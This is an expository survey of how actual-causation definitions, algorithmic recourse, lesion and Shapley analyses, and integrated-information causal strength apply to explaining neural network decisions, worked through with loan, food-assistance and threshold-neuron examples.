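To test a possible cause, we set each feature in the cause to the opposite of its actual value, keep each feature in the contingency at its actual value, and let every other feature, called "natural", follow its equation.

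The first applicant's risk is 0.66. Setting high expenses to 0 lowers it to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Setting negative cash flow to 0 changes *X*₄ to 1, and the risk stays high. If we also hold *X*₄ at 0, the risk falls below 0.5, so negative cash flow is a cause with *X*₄ as its contingency. There are no other causes. Treating the features as independent gives the same two causes here, since changing either one while the other features stay fixed changes the output.

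The second applicant is also high risk. Under independence, the causes are {*X*₁, *X*₃}, {*X*₁, *X*₄} and {*X*₃, *X*₄}. With the links, they are {*X*₁} and {*X*₃, *X*₄}, the latter with *X*₂ held fixed. Income is now enough by itself because, under the equations, a high income would also have lowered this applicant's expenses. The first two pairs found under independence contain {*X*₁} and so fail AC3, which is the kind of error the derivation predicts.

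### Testing many contingencies at once

With *n* features and three roles, there are up to 3ⁿ cases to try. Strobel and colleagues reduce the work by adding a fourth role, "undecided", for a feature that might be either natural or in the contingency. A set of roles with some features undecided stands for a whole region of cases. Their program works as follows:

1. Take the possible causes in order of size, and skip any that contains a cause already found. This enforces AC3.
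2. Reverse the features in the possible cause and leave all the others undecided.
3. Work out the range of values each feature could take. To do this, the program replaces logic with arithmetic that agrees with it on 0 and 1, so that "*a* and *b*" becomes *ab* and "*a* or *b*" becomes *a* + *b* − *ab*. An undecided feature's range covers both its actual value and whatever its equation could give.
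4. Pass these ranges through the network layer by layer to get a lower and an upper limit on the risk.
5. If the whole range is at least 0.5, discard the region. If the whole range is below 0.5, the possible cause passes AC2. Otherwise, split the region in two by making one undecided feature natural in one half and part of the contingency in the other, and repeat steps 3 to 5.

For the first applicant's high income, the limits on the risk start at 0.08 and 1.00, which are too far apart to show whether high income is a cause. After the program splits on *X*₂ and *X*₃, the limits in all four regions are above 0.5, so high income is not a cause. The limits may be wider than the range of risks that can occur, but this leads only to extra splits, never to a wrong answer. Strobel and colleagues prove that the program finds every cause and a smallest contingency for each.

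In the worst case, the program is slower than trying every case, because it visits about twice as many states and each takes longer to check. It saves time only by discarding regions early. Strobel and colleagues tested it on randomly generated causal models, each with a trained network, and allowed 180 seconds per run. They increased the number of features in steps of two, starting from six.

| Method | Most features with every run finished | Fewest features with every run timed out |
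|---|---|---|
| Strobel and colleagues | 28 | 34 |
| trying every case | 20 | 22 |
| heuristic search | 12 | 16 |
| integer programming | none | 10 |

At 20 features, the program had a median time of 5.8 seconds, compared with 92 seconds for trying every case. On causal models with 10 features, increasing the network from 96 hidden units to 8,160 had little effect on the running time. The number of features limits the program, and 28 may be enough for a loan form but is far too few for a photograph.

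The causes were often large. Of the 10,885 found in these tests, only 18.5 percent contained five features or fewer. Causes may be larger in these random causal models than in realistic ones, but a complete list of such large causes would be of little use to an applicant.

### What "spurious" means in the food-assistance study

Strobel and colleagues also applied the program to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, the largest food-assistance programme in the United States. They trained a network to predict whether a review would find an error in a household's benefits, so that officials could choose which cases to review. The network has 20 yes-or-no input features. Ten come from the household's records, and the other ten, such as whether the household passes the asset test, follow from these by federal rules.

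The test data contained 11 distinct profiles that the network flagged for review. The program took a median of 4.6 seconds per profile, compared with 43.2 seconds for trying every case. The program found a median of 23 causes. When Strobel and colleagues removed the links between features, the median rose to 50, and they report that 14.9 percent of the causes found this way (167 of 1,118) were spurious.

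The derivation above shows that none of these can be spurious in the sense of failing AC2. The paper instead changes the features in the set, recalculates the ten derived features from the rules, and counts the set as spurious if the network still flags the household. This is the but-for test applied to a set, since it holds nothing fixed. The first loan applicant's negative cash flow would also fail this test, because changing it changes the decision only when *X*₄ is held fixed, yet the paper counts it as a cause.

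The stricter test makes sense here because a contingency can describe a household that cannot exist. One derived feature records whether a household has an elderly or disabled member. It restates the fact of having an elderly member in broader terms and isn't an effect of it, so no household could gain an elderly member while this feature stays at "no". But the program may also hold derived features fixed when it searches with the links in place, so some of the 23 causes could depend on impossible households too. A fair comparison would apply the same test to both lists.

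In the random models, treating the input features as independent usually produced causes that were valid but larger than necessary. Of the 15,776 causes found this way, 74.3 percent were of this kind and 20.7 percent matched a true cause exactly. Strobel and colleagues classed only 5 percent as spurious.

They also caution that the 14.9 percent depends on this causal model and this network. The network is weak. Its accuracy is 62.8 percent, and always giving the more common answer would score 60.3 percent. A cause may also include a derived feature such as "eligible", which a caseworker can change only by changing the facts behind it.

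### Explanations that guide action

A rejected applicant usually wants to know what to do next. Researchers call this problem algorithmic recourse. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that finding a nearby input with a better label does not solve it. In their example, a bank lends if income plus five times savings exceeds $225,000. An applicant with an income of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. People in this example save 30 percent of any extra income.

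| Change | Income | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| raise savings only | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| raise income and hold savings fixed | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| raise income and let savings follow | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

Each change brings her exactly to the limit, so in practice she needs slightly more. A search for nearby inputs considers only the first two rows. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on such an input is guaranteed to work in general only if the features she changes affect no others. Otherwise she may be told to change more than necessary, as in the second row, or the advice may fail. For example, moving a rice paddy uphill for a better yield also makes it colder, by about 1°C for every 100 metres.

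They propose searching instead for the action that takes the least effort, using the causal model to work out its consequences. The search also separates features that a person can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those that can change only through others, such as a credit score, and those that cannot change at all. In German credit data, one 32-year-old man would have to wait six years to match the nearest input with a better rating. The causal search found that he could get a better rating by waiting one year and asking for $800 less. For 50 people, acting on the nearest input took on average 39 percent more effort than following the causal search's results with one type of classifier, and 65 percent more with another.

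The causal search unsurprisingly found actions that required less effort, since it looks for the easiest action that works and can choose the other method's action if none is easier. Karimi and colleagues also calculated the effort for both methods within a causal model that they had fitted themselves. The experiment therefore does not show that the advice would work for real borrowers.

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, distinguishes more sharply between explaining a model and guiding action. In his version of the bank, everyone with more than a million in savings rents a safety deposit box, so everyone with a box gets a loan. A network might learn to approve anyone with a box. "You have a box" would then correctly explain its output, but advising an applicant to rent one would be absurd, since renting a box doesn't help an applicant qualify under the bank's actual rule.

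Beckers also finds a gap in the table's less demanding advice, that an income just over $85,000 is enough. An applicant who hears this may spend her savings, and the bank will then reject her again. An explanation should therefore list the variables that nobody may interfere with. Not interfering with her savings is different from holding them fixed, because they have to keep growing with her income. The contingency in the modified definition records only what we hold fixed, so it cannot include this warning.

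Beckers builds the warning into his account of what guarantees an outcome:

- **Weak sufficiency.** An income of $50,000 and an initial deposit of $25,000 guarantee the loan if nobody interferes with anything else. Savings are then $40,000 and the total is $250,000. If the applicant spends $20,000 of the savings, she no longer qualifies.
- **Direct sufficiency.** Savings of $45,001 guarantee the loan whatever happens to the other variables.
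- **Strong sufficiency.** The guarantee holds whatever happens to the other variables, except for a stated list that nobody may interfere with.

Beckers then defines an actual cause as part of a minimal guarantee of the third kind, provided that some alternative value would not have guaranteed the outcome at least as well. Suppose a loan applicant earns $250,000 and has $125,000 in savings. Her income alone guarantees the loan and an income of $200,000 would not, so her income is a cause. Under the modified definition, it is only part of a cause, together with her savings, because the savings would have been enough without it. Beckers's definition is useful to her if she is thinking of spending all her savings and taking a lower-paid job.

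One of Beckers's examples bears on the dispute about switches. Either of two recruiters can reject a candidate. One rejects everyone who is religious, and the other rejects everyone who is not. A religious candidate would also have been rejected if she were not religious, so the process passes a fairness test that changes only her religion and lets the effects follow. Beckers holds that her religion caused the rejection and that the process is unfair. The example has the same equations as the switch that Lee and Bareinboim refuse to count as a cause. Few people would deny that the candidate's religion caused her rejection, which is a reason to doubt that intuitions about the switch should decide between definitions.

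### If the causal model is wrong

All of this work starts from a causal model of the world outside the network. Strobel and colleagues assume that their model is faithful, and Beckers assumes perfect knowledge. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that when an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee its result without knowing the true equations, however much data they have. This is because two causal models can give the same predictions for every observation and experiment but different predictions about what would have happened to a particular person.

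The second loan applicant shows how this affects causes. He has a low income and high expenses. Suppose that 80 percent of people with high incomes have high expenses, and 20 percent of people with low incomes do. At least two accounts fit these figures:

| Account | The applicant's expenses if his income had been high | Is his income a cause by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| for 80% of people, expenses match income; for 20%, they do the opposite | low | yes |
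| for 60%, expenses match income; 20% always have high expenses; 20% never do | high | no |

The equation *X*₃ = *X*₁ ⊕ *U*₃ expresses the first account. Under the second, his expenses must be high whatever his income, so a higher income would not have lowered them or changed his risk rating. The causes are then the same three pairs that we get by assuming the features are independent. Even an experiment that assigned incomes at random could not decide between the two accounts, because both predict 80 percent and 20 percent.

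Errors of this kind can make advice fail. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated loan applications with seven features, so they knew the true equations, and then based advice on equations fitted to the data. When they fitted straight lines, the advice worked for 19 percent of people with a logistic regression classifier, 80 percent with a small neural network and 94 percent with a random forest. Averaging over many possible equations raised all three figures to 100 percent and made the recommended changes only slightly larger. But this method still needs the correct causal graph, which the researchers supplied.

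The derivation of contrastive sets holds however the features are linked. An applicant who changes the features in such a set and keeps every other feature the same gets the new decision, whichever causal model is right. But she needs the causal model to tell whether a smaller change would have been enough, and whether her changes will affect other features.

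## Which synapses made a neuron fire

A loan applicant cannot be sure how a higher income would have affected her expenses. Engineers know the equations inside a neural network, but they still face a question that Albantakis and colleagues ask along with one about AlphaGo: "Which combination of synapses caused the neuron to fire?" A synapse is the junction through which one nerve cell signals to another, and its counterpart in an artificial network is the weighted connection between two units.

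### One neuron under every test

A threshold neuron fires when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value. Suppose one has three excitatory inputs, A, B and C, with weights 4, 2 and 2, and an inhibitory input, D, with weight −5. It fires when the sum is 4 or more. On one occasion A, B and C are active and D is not, so the sum is 8 and the neuron fires.

| Change | Sum | Does it fire? |
|---|---|---|
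| none | 8 | yes |
| A silent | 4 | yes |
| B silent, or C silent | 6 | yes |
| D active | 3 | no |
| A and B silent, or A and C silent | 2 | no |
| B and C silent | 4 | yes |

The only but-for cause is D's silence. A is the strongest active input, but it is not a but-for cause because B and C alone would still supply the 4 needed for the neuron to fire.

Under the modified definition, the causes are {D}, {A, B} and {A, C}. These are the contrastive sets, because the inputs do not affect one another. The original and updated definitions also count A, B and C as causes individually. To show that A is a cause, we suppose B was silent, which makes the sum 6 with A and 2 without it. For B or C, we suppose A was silent.

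The minimal sufficient sets are {A, D} and {B, C, D}. Both include D's silence because an active D would outweigh any excitation, leaving a sum of at most 3. *Lost in translation*, which discusses causation in neural systems, describes each factor in a complex system as an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient set. A fits this description. It is insufficient alone because the neuron cannot fire if D is active, but it is a necessary part of {A, D}, which is itself unnecessary because {B, C, D} is also sufficient. Halpern's 2008 paper on defaults studies a definition based on Richard Wright's similar legal test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. For this neuron, such a test counts A, B, C and D each as a cause, as the earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions do.

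D's silence has responsibility 1, and A, B and C each have 1/2, even though A has twice the weight of B or C.

### Signals that arrive one after another

A unit in an artificial network usually adds up its inputs all at once. In a nerve cell, A's signal might arrive first and make the cell fire before anything comes from B or C. We can represent this with two more variables. *F*₁ is 1 if the neuron fires on A's signal, and *F*₂ is 1 if it fires only after the signals from B and C arrive. Here *F*₁ = 1 and *F*₂ = 0.

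If we silence A and hold *F*₂ at 0, the neuron never fires, so A is now a cause by itself. B and C are no longer part of any cause, just as Billy's throw is not a cause once Suzy's rock has hit. D's silence is still a but-for cause. As with the rocks, the extra variables change what counts as a cause without changing the final result for any pattern of inputs.

### The philosophers' neuron diagrams

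Philosophers who write about causation often use "neuron diagrams", a notation for causal puzzles that David Lewis popularised. The diagrams are not models of nerve cells or network units. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) explain in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* that each neuron stands for an event, and a shaded neuron has fired, meaning that the event occurred. An arrow stimulates the next neuron, and a line that ends in a black dot inhibits it. In the classic diagrams, which have no learned weights, one stimulating signal is enough to make an ordinary neuron fire, and one inhibitory signal stops it from firing.

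*A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (Walkingshaw and Erwig, 2011) gives an example in which a general and a major both order a private to charge. The simplest diagram has an arrow from each officer to the private, and the paper's program identifies either order as a cause. Walkingshaw and Erwig then add a neuron for the major's "effective" order, which the general's order inhibits. The program now identifies only the general's order as a cause, although the private still responds to every combination of orders in the same way.

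Authors can invent new kinds of neuron to fit a particular story, which critics call ad hoc, but the diagrams are still convenient test cases. Vervoort and Nikolaev turned 25 of them into text and asked chatbots for the causes. They took the correct answers from a standard book on causation, or used their own judgement when the book didn't cover a diagram. A good result therefore shows agreement with philosophers' intuitions about events. It gives no information about how networks or brains work.

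### Should a silent input count as a cause?

The neuron fired because D was silent, which may seem odd. One could exclude silent inputs as causes, but nothing in the equations justifies this. Let D′ be 1 when D is silent and 0 when it is active. The neuron then fires if 4A + 2B + 2C + 5D′ is at least 9, which describes a neuron with four excitatory inputs, all active. This relabels D's states without changing when the neuron fires. Albantakis and colleagues make the same point about the bodyguard and the poison.

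Not every silent input is a cause, however. In another of their examples, a neuron has four equal excitatory inputs, A, B, C and D, and fires if at least three are active. A, B and C are active and D is silent. Activating D would only have added to the sum, so its silence is not a cause under either their account or the modified definition.

The stronger objection is that silent inputs can far outnumber active ones in the list of causes. If our neuron had a thousand silent inhibitory inputs, each with weight −5, the silence of each would be a but-for cause with responsibility 1, while A would still have responsibility of only 1/2. The list would be correct but useless to someone who wanted to know which signals had made the neuron fire.

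Halpern's ranking of situations by how normal they are could shorten the list. If D rarely fires, its silence no longer counts as a cause, because a situation in which it fires is less normal than what happened. The silence does count if D fires almost constantly and has just paused. This seems the right distinction, but a researcher would have to observe D on many inputs to learn how it usually behaves.

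Another option is to treat D's silence as a background condition. Albantakis and colleagues do this for a voter who always votes no. In our neuron, this option leaves {A, B} and {A, C} as the causes and reduces the minimal sufficient sets to {A} and {B, C}. It suits someone asking which active inputs drove the neuron. It would be a poor choice if A, B and C had been active all along and the neuron fired only when D went silent.

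### Silencing a neuron, cutting a connection, changing a weight

"Removing an input" can mean any of three interventions:

- Silencing the sending neuron sets its activity to 0, which affects everything it connects to.
- Cutting one connection sets the signal to one receiver to 0, while the sender's other receivers still get theirs.
- Changing a weight alters the receiver's equation, and the change remains for later inputs.

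The table compares them for the four-input neuron. In the first column, we reverse the sender's activity by silencing A, B or C, or by activating D.

| Input | Reverse the sender | Cut the connection | Change the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | still fires | still fires | stops if the weight is below 0 |
| B or C | still fires | still fires | stops if the weight is below −2 |
| D | stops | still fires | still fires at any weight |

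D's silence is a but-for cause, but the weight of its synapse made no difference on this occasion, because a silent sender contributes 0 whatever the weight. A's activity is not a but-for cause, but its weight is one if we allow negative weights as alternatives. If the only alternative is 0, changing A's weight has the same effect as cutting its connection.

A synapse can be a cause only if the causal model has a variable for it, so no synapse can be a cause in a model whose only variables are neurons. The variable could represent the signal the connection carries, such as 4A for the first input, so that the arrival of that signal can be a cause. Or it could represent the connection's weight, which would otherwise be a constant in the equation, so that the weight being 4 can be a cause.

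Silencing a neuron and cutting one of its connections can give different results when the neuron affects the outcome through two paths. Suppose S excites N with weight 2 and also excites H, which inhibits N with weight −2. Another neuron, R, excites N with weight 2. N fires when its weighted inputs sum to at least 2, and H fires whenever S's signal reaches it. S and R are both active.

| Intervention | From S | From H | From R | Sum | Does N fire? |
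|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| silence S | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| cut S to N | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | no |
| cut S to H | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | yes |
| cut both | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | yes |

N still fires when S is silenced, because silencing S removes both the excitation and the inhibition. Cutting only the direct connection stops N from firing, and cutting the other connection as well makes it fire again. The signal on the direct connection is therefore a but-for cause of N's firing, but S's activity is not.

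The modified definition does count S's activity as a cause, because we can silence S while holding H at its actual value of 1, which has the same effect on N as cutting the direct connection. The case resembles that of the assassin who adds poison only because the bodyguard has added an antidote, which Halpern needed the notion of normality to handle. With a variable for each connection, we can describe S's role without settling that dispute, by saying that S's direct signal was needed to offset the inhibition S itself produced.

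### Removing parts one at a time

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found this pattern in a network not designed to show it. An evolutionary algorithm had chosen the network's connections and weights for playing the arcade game Space Invaders. The network had 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve of the neurons were inputs that described two game frames, and six were outputs for the possible actions. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human player.

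They removed each neuron by disabling its connections, and also cut each connection separately. They tested each removal in 512 trials of 16 games. Removing either of two input neurons did the most damage, while most of the other neuron removals made little difference. Removing neuron 0 made little difference even though it disabled 11 connections. Yet the most damaging cut to a single connection was to one of those 11, the connection from neuron 0 to itself.

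Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". An input called neuron −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it.

| Removed | Effect on play |
|---|---|
| neuron 0 and all its connections | little |
| the connection from 0 to itself | the largest loss from any single cut |
| the connection from −4 to 0 | little |
| both of these connections | performance restored |

Without its self-inhibition, neuron 0 wins the competition between outputs too often, and the player does nothing. Cutting its input from neuron −4 as well solves the problem. Neuroscientists first described this kind of recovery in cats and call it the Sprague effect. A second lesion partly or completely restores a behaviour that the first one disrupted. Here the recovery needs no learning or rewiring, since the remaining weights stayed fixed.

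Fakhar and Hilgetag also cite an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which games still started. Some transistors seemed specific to particular games. Jonas and Kording called this "grossly misleading", because each transistor only carries out a simple function that isn't specific to any one game.

### Removing parts in combination

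Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed parts in combination. They put the neurons in 1,000 random orders, removed them one after another without restoring any, and recorded how much each removal changed the score. They did the same with the connections. This gave about 70,000 different combinations, with 16 games for each. Averaging a part's effects gives an estimate of its Shapley value. Neuron 0 now ranked first among the neurons and its connection to itself first among the connections, while the connection from −4 to 0 had a negative value.

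They conclude that single removals give a biased ranking. The results for the connections support this well, because the mechanism explains them. The mechanism explains neuron 0's rank less well, since removing that neuron always removes both its self-inhibition and its input from −4. The Shapley value also averages over many badly damaged networks. When a part's turn comes in a random order, half of the other parts are missing on average, so a part with a high Shapley value may not matter much in the intact network. And since the outcome is the average game score, the values measure how much each part contributes to playing well in general, and don't explain why the network chose a particular move.

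We can apply the same method to the single firing of our four-input neuron. The neuron still fires when we silence any one input, so silencing them one at a time doesn't show which inputs made it fire. The table gives each input's responsibility and its Shapley values for silencing inputs in combination and for reversing them.

| Input | Responsibility | Shapley value, silencing | Shapley value, reversing |
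|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 7/12 |

Combined silencing finds the redundant inputs and, unlike responsibility, ranks A above B and C. But it gives D nothing, because it shares the limitation of every fixed substitute. Reversing the inputs instead ranks D first.

### Weights and activity as guides to importance

Later experiments used combined removals to check two quicker ways of judging a neuron's importance. One was the average size of the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, compared this average with each hidden neuron's Shapley value in small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, with and without regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights small. In unregularised networks with about 50 hidden neurons, just enough for the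 task, weight size and Shapley value were almost uncorrelated. The correlation rose in larger networks and was high under L1 regularisation at every size.

They also removed groups of neurons from networks with 200 hidden neurons, training each kind of network ten times.

| Removed | Accuracy with regularisation | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| the 40 highest-ranked neurons | falls to chance | falls to 50% |
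| the 160 lowest-ranked neurons | unchanged | falls slightly |

The two groups make up the whole hidden layer, so in the regularised networks the top 40 neurons are enough for normal accuracy, and the other 160 cannot replace them. Without regularisation, the other 160 still classify half the digits correctly, which suggests more redundancy. Removing one neuron at a time would then be more likely to miss a neuron that contributes.

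A neuron's activity can also be a poor guide to its causal contribution. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) studied a recurrent network that continued a chaotic sequence of numbers. They removed combinations of its neurons to calculate each neuron's contribution to the output at every moment. One neuron's activity barely fluctuated, but its contribution was large because later steps transformed its faint signal. In a simpler test with 30 artificial signals, doubling the sum of the signals doubled each one's contribution, although the signals had not changed.

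Researchers can do some of these experiments on living brains. *Connectomes*, a review of research on maps of neural connections, describes a simulation of a fruit fly's whole brain in which researchers silence neurons to test whether they are necessary and activate them to test whether they are sufficient. Experiments on living flies have confirmed some of the simulation's predictions. To show that the silence of an inhibitory neuron like D was necessary, researchers would activate the neuron. They cannot yet manipulate individual synapses on a large scale in living animals, so comparing the effect of silencing S with that of cutting its direct connection is much easier in a simulation.

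## Measuring causal strength over all counterfactual states

The neuron with weights 4, 2, 2 and −5 fired while A, B and C were active and D was inactive. We looked for the causes by changing some inputs and keeping the others as they were. Albantakis and colleagues, who posed the question about synapses, use a different method in the 2019 version of their paper. They let the inputs outside the candidate cause take every possible state, weight those states equally, and measure in bits how much more likely the candidate cause makes the outcome.

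They think that definitions of actual causation have grown by adding a clause for each new counterexample. Even if such a definition fits every story about rocks and prisoners, that gives little assurance that it works for neural networks, where people have few intuitions to check it against. They therefore start from general requirements and see which verdicts follow.

### Five requirements

The account covers two successive steps of a system, such as two neighbouring layers of a network. Let *x* be a set of elements at the first step, in their actual states, and *y* a set of elements at the second step, in theirs. The five requirements come from integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness:

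- **Realization.** The change from the first state to the second must be possible under the system's rules, and only states that occurred can be causes or effects. This corresponds to AC1.
- **Composition.** A set of elements can be a cause or an effect, just as a single element can.
- **Information.** *x* and *y* must make each other more probable than they would be if the other's state were unspecified.
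- **Integration.** A set of elements must do this to a greater degree than its parts do separately.
- **Exclusion.** Each event has at most one actual cause and at most one actual effect, namely the one with the strongest link.

### From averages to bits

The basic quantity is the probability of an output when we force *x* and average over everything else:

π(*y* | *x*) = (1/*N*) Σ *p*(*y* | do(*x*, *w*))

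The sum runs over all *N* joint states *w* of the first-step elements outside *x*. If *y* contains several outputs, we calculate this for each output and multiply the results, so that a correlation due to some other shared input does not count as an influence of *x*. π(*y*) is the same quantity with nothing forced. Bayes' rule gives the reverse probability, π(*x* | *y*), starting from equal odds for every state of *x*. An earlier version of the paper calls the following two quantities ratios, though they are logarithms of ratios:

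effect ratio = log₂( π(*y* | *x*) / π(*y*) )

cause ratio = log₂( π(*x* | *y*) / π(*x*) )

A negative value means that *x* made *y* less likely, so *x* is not a cause. The two ratios are equal when *y* is a single output, as Albantakis and colleagues note.

The integration requirement needs a further test. We divide *y* into parts, link each part to separate elements of *x*, and replace the severed connections with averages. Among all such partitions, we choose the one that loses the least information. If π\* is the probability under that partition, the strength of the link from *y* back to its cause is

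strength = log₂( π(*x* | *y*) / π\*(*x* | *y*) )

Suppose an OR gate and an AND gate share two inputs, A = 1 and B = 0, so that the OR gate outputs 1 and the AND gate outputs 0. These outputs occur only when exactly one input is on, so they give the actual input state a probability of 1/2. The partition that loses the least information links the OR gate only to A and the AND gate only to B. An OR output of 1 gives A = 1 a probability of 2/3, and an AND output of 0 gives B = 0 a probability of 2/3, so the product is 4/9. The causal strength is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of 1/2 to 4/9, which is log₂(9/8), or about 0.17 bits. If the gates had separate inputs, partitioning them would lose no information, and the pair of outputs would have no joint cause.

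With a single output, the only partition separates it from every input, so the strength equals the cause ratio. The actual cause of *y* is the set *x* with the greatest strength. If a smaller set within *x* is equally strong, the smaller set is the actual cause. If several sets tie and none contains another, one of them is the actual cause, but which one is undetermined.

### OR and AND, the other way round

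The table applies these rules to three gates whose inputs A and B are both 1. The "same" gate outputs 1 when its inputs are equal.

| Gate | States with output 1 | A alone | A and B | Actual cause | Causes under the modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 3 of 4 | 0.415 bits | 0.415 bits | A or B, undetermined | A and B together |
| AND | 1 of 4 | 1 bit | 2 bits | A and B together | A and B separately |
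| same | 2 of 4 | 0 bits | 1 bit | A and B together | A and B separately |

For the OR gate, A = 1 raises the probability that the output is 1 from 3/4 to 1, which gives a causal strength of log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415. Adding B doesn't raise the probability further, so the pair does not count as a cause. For the AND gate, A = 1 raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2, and it reaches 1 only when both inputs are 1.

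The OR gate corresponds to the forest fire that needed one match, and the AND gate to the fire that needed two. Albantakis and colleagues object that the modified definition reverses the logical structure of the two cases.

The formula for strength explains the reversal. For a single output with no randomness, the strength of *x* is log₂( π(*y* | *x*) / π(*y*) ). Since π(*y*) is fixed, the strength is greatest when π(*y* | *x*) is 1, which means that *x* guarantees the output whatever the values of the other inputs. The complete input always guarantees the output, so the maximum is always log₂(1/π(*y*)), and the smallest sets that reach it are the sufficient sets. The modified definition instead gives the contrastive sets when inputs are independent. By the duality described earlier, either collection determines the other, so for these gates the two accounts use the same facts, one to identify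 what guaranteed the fire and the other to identify what would have prevented it.

Albantakis and colleagues say only that their account "typically" finds a sufficient set in such cases, but the argument shows that it always does. It also implies that a figure in the earlier version of their paper is wrong. For Weslake's lamp, which lights if at least two of its three switches match, that version gives the two matching switches a strength of 1.95 bits and all three switches 0.363. The lamp lights in 21 of its 27 states, and the matching pair guarantees the light, so the pair's strength should also be log₂(27/21), or 0.363. The correction doesn't change the verdict, because adding the third switch doesn't increase the strength.

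Votes show how far the two accounts can differ. Eleven people choose between two candidates, and six votes are enough to win.

| Result | Winning votes in each cause, modified definition | Winning votes in the cause, Albantakis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | 1 | 6 |
| 8–3 | 3 | 6 |
| 10–1 | 5 | 6 |
| 11–0 | 6 | 6 |

Albantakis and colleagues consider the changing numbers in the middle column a fault, because a candidate needs six votes to win whatever the final count. But the column correctly shows how many votes would have had to change, which a losing candidate might want to know.

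The strength does not measure how close a result was either. Half of all possible combinations of votes elect the winner, so the cause has a strength of 1 bit in every row, whether the result was a landslide or was decided by a single vote. The degree of responsibility, by contrast, was 1 in the closest of these results and 1/6 in the most lopsided. Similarly, every message that the spam filter catches gets a maximum strength of 0.415 bits, because six of the eight possible messages are spam. The strength measures how unusual the output is across all inputs.

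### When averaging and fixing disagree

An exclusive-or gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose input A is 1 and input B is 0. Changing either input while keeping the other fixed changes the output, so A and B are both but-for causes.

If we average over B instead, the output equals 1 half the time, whatever A is. So A = 1 alone has a strength of 0 and cannot be a cause. The same is true of B = 0, and only the pair is a cause, with a strength of 1 bit.

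Albantakis and colleagues argue that averaging better reflects the mechanism, because the gate responds to a difference between its inputs, not to either one alone. They add that fixing the other input obscures the kind of mechanism involved. When both inputs are 1, an AND gate and a "same" gate respond identically to a change in either input. The two gates differ only when both inputs are 0, a state that the but-for test never reaches because it changes only one input.

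This is a good reason to average when describing the gate, but it is less convincing when explaining one output. Someone who can set A has complete control over the result if they know B, and none otherwise. A rejected loan applicant is usually like someone who knows B, because the rest of her file is settled. Telling her that a feature had zero strength would mislead her if changing it would have reversed the decision.

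The strength of A = 1 also doesn't depend on the values of the other inputs, as long as the output is the same. The average causal effects of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, which could not explain individual decisions, have the same property. Here the actual state of the other inputs matters only because it determines which sets are candidates.

In the prisoner example, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner. Five of the eight possible combinations of their actions lead to death. C's action guarantees death and has a strength of log₂(8/5), or 0.678 bits, so C is the actual cause. But A's loading raises the probability of death from 5/8 to 3/4 when B and C are left open, which gives it an effect ratio of 0.263. The account therefore counts death as an actual effect of A loading the gun, even though B never fired it and the loading is not an actual cause of the death.

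Albantakis and colleagues defend this split between causes and effects. They look for an effect by starting from the loading and leaving B's decision open, and for a cause by starting from the death. They also show that the effect disappears if we treat B's failure to shoot as a fixed background condition. That gives the ordinary answer, but the analyst has to decide that B's inaction belongs to the background.

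### The neuron in bits

The neuron fires in five of its 16 input states, and D is silent in all five. In four of them, A is active and B and C can be in any state. In the fifth, A is silent and B and C are both active.

| Inputs in their actual states | States in which the neuron fires | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| B, or C | 3 of 8 | 0.26 bits |
| A | 4 of 8 | 0.68 bits |
| A and B, or A and C | 2 of 4 | 0.68 bits |
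| B and C | 2 of 4 | 0.68 bits |
| D | 5 of 8 | 1 bit |
| B and D, or C and D | 3 of 4 | 1.26 bits |
| A and D | 4 of 4 | 1.68 bits |
| B, C and D | 2 of 2 | 1.68 bits |

The maximum causal strength is log₂(16/5), or about 1.68 bits. {A, D} and {B, C, D} both reach it and neither contains the other, so the actual cause is undetermined between them. A bigger set such as {A, B, D} is just as strong but is ruled out because it contains {A, D}.

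Individually, the inputs rank D first, then A, then B and C tied, the same order as their Shapley values when we reversed inputs instead of silencing them. Averaging over both states of D captures its effect, which silencing missed because D was already silent. If we treat D's silence as background, the neuron fires in five of the eight remaining states. The cause is then undetermined between {A} and {B, C}, and its strength is only 0.68 bits, one bit less than when D's silence counts as part of the cause.

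Albantakis and colleagues prove a theorem about threshold neurons whose *n* inputs all have the same weight. If such a neuron fires when at least *k* inputs are active, then:

1. The actual cause of its firing is a set of exactly *k* active inputs. If more than *k* are active, which of these sets is the cause remains undetermined.
2. Any set of *k* or fewer active inputs has the firing as its actual effect. No other set of inputs has an actual effect.

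Their example is the neuron with four inputs and a threshold of 3 that fired with A, B and C active and D silent. The cause of the firing is {A, B, C}, again with a strength of 1.68 bits, because five of the 16 input states make the neuron fire. Treating D as permanently silent raises the strength to 3 bits, since only one of the eight remaining states makes the neuron fire. D's silence worked against firing in this example, although it helped our neuron fire.

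The theorem does not cover our neuron, because its weights (4, 2, 2 and −5) are unequal. The neuron's two candidate causes also differ in size. A version of the theorem's first part still holds for unequal weights, because the argument about sufficient sets applies to any deterministic rule.

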